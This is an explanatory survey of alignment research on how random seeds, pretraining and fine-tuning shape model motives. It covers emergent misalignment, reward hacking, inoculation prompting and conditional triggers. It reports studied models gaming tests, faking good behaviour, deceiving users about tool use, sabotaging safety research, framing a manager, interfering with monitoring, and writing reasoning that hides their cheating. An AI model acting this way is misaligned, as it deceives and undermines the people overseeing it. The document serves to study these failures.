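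In another of their tests, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and usually went for the gem. This may not reflect a general preference for colour over shape. In 2023, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and concluded that the agents found the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The choice could change when they repeated the training with a different random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a training run.

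Language models can vary in the same way. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small part of the network. Their accuracy on ordinary test questions was between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on questions like whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer", it ranged from 0% to 66%. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google found similar differences in several kinds of system, including one that looks for eye disease. Versions of that system that did equally well on the usual test performed differently on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. D'Amour and his colleagues called the problem underspecification, which is close to what philosophers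 call underdetermination.

These studies suggest that the random starting point and the order of the training examples, both of which depend on the seed, can influence the outcome of training. They don't show how much either matters for a large model's motives. All 100 copies of BERT started from the same pretrained network, so the variation arose during a short final stage of training. But the copies varied in a skill, judging sentences, rather than in their motives.

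### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, finished language models on programs with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. This kind of fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers instead of rewarding it, but it leaves a similar choice open. The model could fit the examples by writing insecure programs and otherwise staying the same, or by becoming harmful in general.

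The general solution seems to be easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work that compared the two solutions and found the general one more efficient and more stable. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the examples with a smaller change to the network, and a stable one survives small disturbances. This supports simplicity as an explanation, but the simplicity depends on pretraining, because "be harmful" is a small change only for a network that has already learned from human text what harmful behaviour is.

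Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell across runs. They looked for a run that fitted the financial advice as well as the others but was less harmful elsewhere, and found none. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they asked more test questions. In this setting, the course of training made little difference to the result. However, they varied only the step size, not what the model learned first, so this isn't a general argument against path dependence.

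They also found signs that the model's earlier training influenced its behavior after fine-tuning. The network's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how well or badly the fine-tuned model answered it. Questions that the pretrained model answered more harmfully also tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, though the correlation was only about 0.3.

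Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made a similar prediction with more models. They measured the distance between the original model's internal response to a question and its average internal response to the training prompts. In 12 combinations of model and training data, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, distance had almost no relation to harmfulness.

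Li and colleagues argue from this that the models had not simply taken on an evil character. When they prompted a model to play such a character, its harmfulness didn't depend on distance. Format mattered too. Rewriting medical advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the misalignment on average. Learning bad medical advice changed a network internally in much the same way as learning bad financial advice, but this change had almost nothing in common with the one produced by insecure code.

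The −0.73 correlation may be misleading for two reasons. Li and colleagues report the network layer with the strongest correlation for each model, and in three of the four sets of training data, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. Still, a model with one new ultimate desire should pursue it wherever it can, and these models behaved much worse on some subjects than on others. They seem to have learned something more like a pattern that spreads to similar cases.

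There is also evidence for the opposite interpretation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified features inside a network that correspond to misaligned characters, and found that strengthening or weakening them changed how misaligned the model was. Both interpretations could be partly right, because a network could contain such a feature and still activate it mostly on questions that resemble its training data.

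The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first suggested that a few good examples were enough to undo the misalignment, but most of this effect turned out to be due to the length of the answers. With lengths equalised, the models could switch between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. A model whose apparent character depends on the length of its training answers probably doesn't have very settled motives.

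### Learning to cheat

The examples so far involve imitation, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported similar effects from reward. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run. The researchers told a model about such tricks, either in its instructions or through specially written documents, and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its real products. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour, sabotage research on AI safety, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although the training had rewarded none of these. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation but left some misbehaviour elsewhere.

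In OpenAI's study of persona features, a version of o3-mini deceived users about its tool use more often as it learned to hack its rewards, while a version that wasn't hacking did so less and less often.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open-weight models. They used difficult programming problems with three ways to cheat. When the instructions described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, the models learned to cheat under most settings. But even in the most misaligned of these runs, only 4–6% of responses across the tests were misaligned.

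Much of the misbehaviour came from one test, in which the model plays an assistant at a trading firm and can expand the firm's AI programme by falsely accusing a human manager of breaking the rules. Two runs of the same small model, which had learned about cheating from documents, differed only in their random seed. The first framed the manager in 65% of trials and the second in 39%. In another test, where the model could interfere with a planned monitoring system, the first did so in 4% of trials and the second in 10%. So even among models that all learn to cheat, chance seems to affect how that learning carries over to other situations.

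The study also provides the clearest evidence about behaviours that a model never tries. With documents alone, two of the four models never learned to cheat, although cheating would have earned reward. When the instructions also described the tricks, all four learned to. The same behaviour earned the most reward in both cases, but with documents alone the two models had not tried it often enough for training to strengthen it.

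In some runs, Golechha and colleagues penalised the model for drifting too far from the original model. Models with a large penalty still cheated, but their written reasoning often seemed to show them solving the problem honestly. Models trained without the penalty more often reasoned openly about the trick, and were also more misaligned elsewhere. The reward depended only on passing the tests and putting the reasoning in the right format, so open and misleading reasoning earned the same reward. The penalty favoured whatever the original model was likely to write, so its earlier training had more influence on which kind of reasoning the model learned.

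A model that falsely accuses a manager, apparently to expand an AI programme, looks more like it is pursuing a goal than one that gives a bad answer to a medical question. But a model that had learned to write what a villain would do would make the same accusation. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter would have to vary what the accusation could achieve, as in the experiment that swapped the mouse's cheese for bread. If the model still accused the manager when doing so couldn't help the programme, then expanding the programme probably wasn't its motive.

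### Giving permission to cheat

Telling a model during training that it may exploit faulty tests is an example of inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction that requests or allows the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In a harmless first test, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. They then trained it on the same answers with "You always speak in Spanish" added to each example. When they removed that instruction after training, the model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

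They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change. The standard training method pushes up the score of each word in an example answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If a Spanish word has a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the push towards capitals remains.

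The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues told models during training that they were malicious, evil assistants. The models still learned to write insecure programs, but they almost stopped being harmful in other ways. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any bad behaviour had no such effect. What a model learns from training also depends on what it already knows, because it has to understand the instruction. In one experiment, an instruction that relied on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

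MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation was the most reliable of the remedies they tested for models trained with rewards. Jose and Stastny reproduced this in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Runs that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a misalignment scale that combined ten measures. Inoculated runs, which learned to cheat with permission, scored about the same as runs that never learned to cheat.

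This is the closest experimental parallel to equally rewarded motives. Both groups learned to cheat and were rewarded according to the same tests, but they behaved differently afterwards. The most likely explanation is pretraining. In the pretraining text, people who cheat when it is against the rules often do other bad things, whereas people who are asked to find faults in a test are mostly doing their job.

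Jose and Stastny then tried to change this association in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke well of hacking and defended it in debates. But when it learned to cheat, its misalignment score rose to between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of those four runs scoring highest would have been 1 in 126.

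In a further experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. This time, a model that learned to cheat also began to answer moral questions that way, while an ordinary model did not. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. They used a few hundred million tokens (small pieces of text), whereas pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions, so a much larger collection of documents might have overridden the old association.

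The result is evidence that pretraining has an influence. It also suggests that a model's answers about its values may not predict how training will affect it. When questioned, the model described hacking as acceptable and harmless, but training it on hacking still made it worse in other respects.

According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Most of those runs had so little misalignment to prevent that a benefit would have been hard to detect.

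### When permission becomes a trigger

An inoculated model may have learned to behave well in general, or to behave badly only when its instructions resemble those from training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the wording of the questions. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against a set of innocuous facts that together suggest the biography of Hitler. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when they saw a certain formatting instruction. Most of the inoculated models almost never did. But the rate was close to 100% when the researchers put back the inoculation instruction, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing.

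Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, sometimes had this effect. So did an instruction to be funny when role-playing, though the effect depended heavily on the random seed. Given that instruction, some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. All of these models had the same pretraining and the same examples, and had passed the same check when given no instruction.

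Other remedies had similar limits. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure programs with harmless conversations, models trained on a mix that was 90% insecure programs gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the question asked for an answer formatted as a computer program. In another experiment, a model was trained on recipes, one in five of which was for poisoned fish, while the rest were safe. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

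Kokotajlo had described this possibility as an if-else compromise, in which an AI pursues one goal under some conditions and another otherwise. It is also a kind of kludge. A single broad motive would have been simpler, but the harmless examples counted against it, and the models learned an exception instead. An exception for questions about fishing looks like a learned association rather than a goal the model pursues.

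The exceptions seem to depend more on an instruction's similarity to the original inoculation than on its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction brings back the suppressed behaviour more strongly when the network's internal response to that instruction is closer to its response to the original inoculation. This measure predicted the effect better than similarity of wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the situations in which bad behaviour was acceptable. Even when an instruction was worded to rule out such a situation, it often still triggered the behaviour, and the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

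How common this is depends on the model and the training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues with Qwen3-32B, which had shown little of the effect before, and got only 3 misaligned answers out of 721. Training a model on its own answers also reduces the effect in some cases. GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions with obvious lies while instructed to lie. When another model had written the lies used in training, the same instruction later led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. The rate fell to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the lies itself, and similar or opposite instructions then had no effect. Models trained by reward normally learn from their own answers, so the results from imitation may exaggerate the problem for them.

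### Inferring motives from behaviour

Behaviour sometimes reveals an agent's motive. Starace and Soule, in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, told a small language model to play characters in a simple grid world. Each character's motivation was wealth, safety, exploration or finishing quickly. Each also had one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil", which the researchers call belief systems. They then trained other networks to identify a character's motivation and outlook from records of its actions.

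| | Motivation | Moral outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possibilities | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 25% | 11% |
| Best accuracy achieved | 98–100% | 34% |
| Information needed to identify it | 2.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Information recovered | 1.95 bits (97%) | 0.52 bits (16%) |

The motivations were easy to identify because they led to different actions. A character that wants wealth collects things, and one that wants to finish quickly takes few steps. These motivations conflict, whereas those of the three parents at the fire all lead to a rescue. The experiment is therefore good evidence that observers can tell motives apart when those motives produce different behaviour. It doesn't show that observers could distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer in training, where both do the same thing.

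The researchers use the term "belief system" for what is often closer to a difference in ultimate desires. They point out that a character may help another out of altruism, because it expects a favour in return, or to build an alliance. These cases were difficult for the networks, even though the researchers had redesigned the world so that 81% of its squares tested the characters' values.

The setting also made the task easier for the networks, which saw written descriptions of each action and of the situation as well as the moves. The prompt assigned each motivation, so the study doesn't show which motivations training would produce. The networks did worse on characters played by a different language model, so they had partly learned how one particular model plays its roles.

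That model's training also affected how it played the roles. In one scene, a prison warden offered a chaotic evil character the chance to help him abuse prisoners. The character instead reported the warden to the authorities, on the grounds that the prisoners' sobbing sounded urgent. Starace and Soule think the model's safety training made many of its evil characters behave better than their profiles called for.
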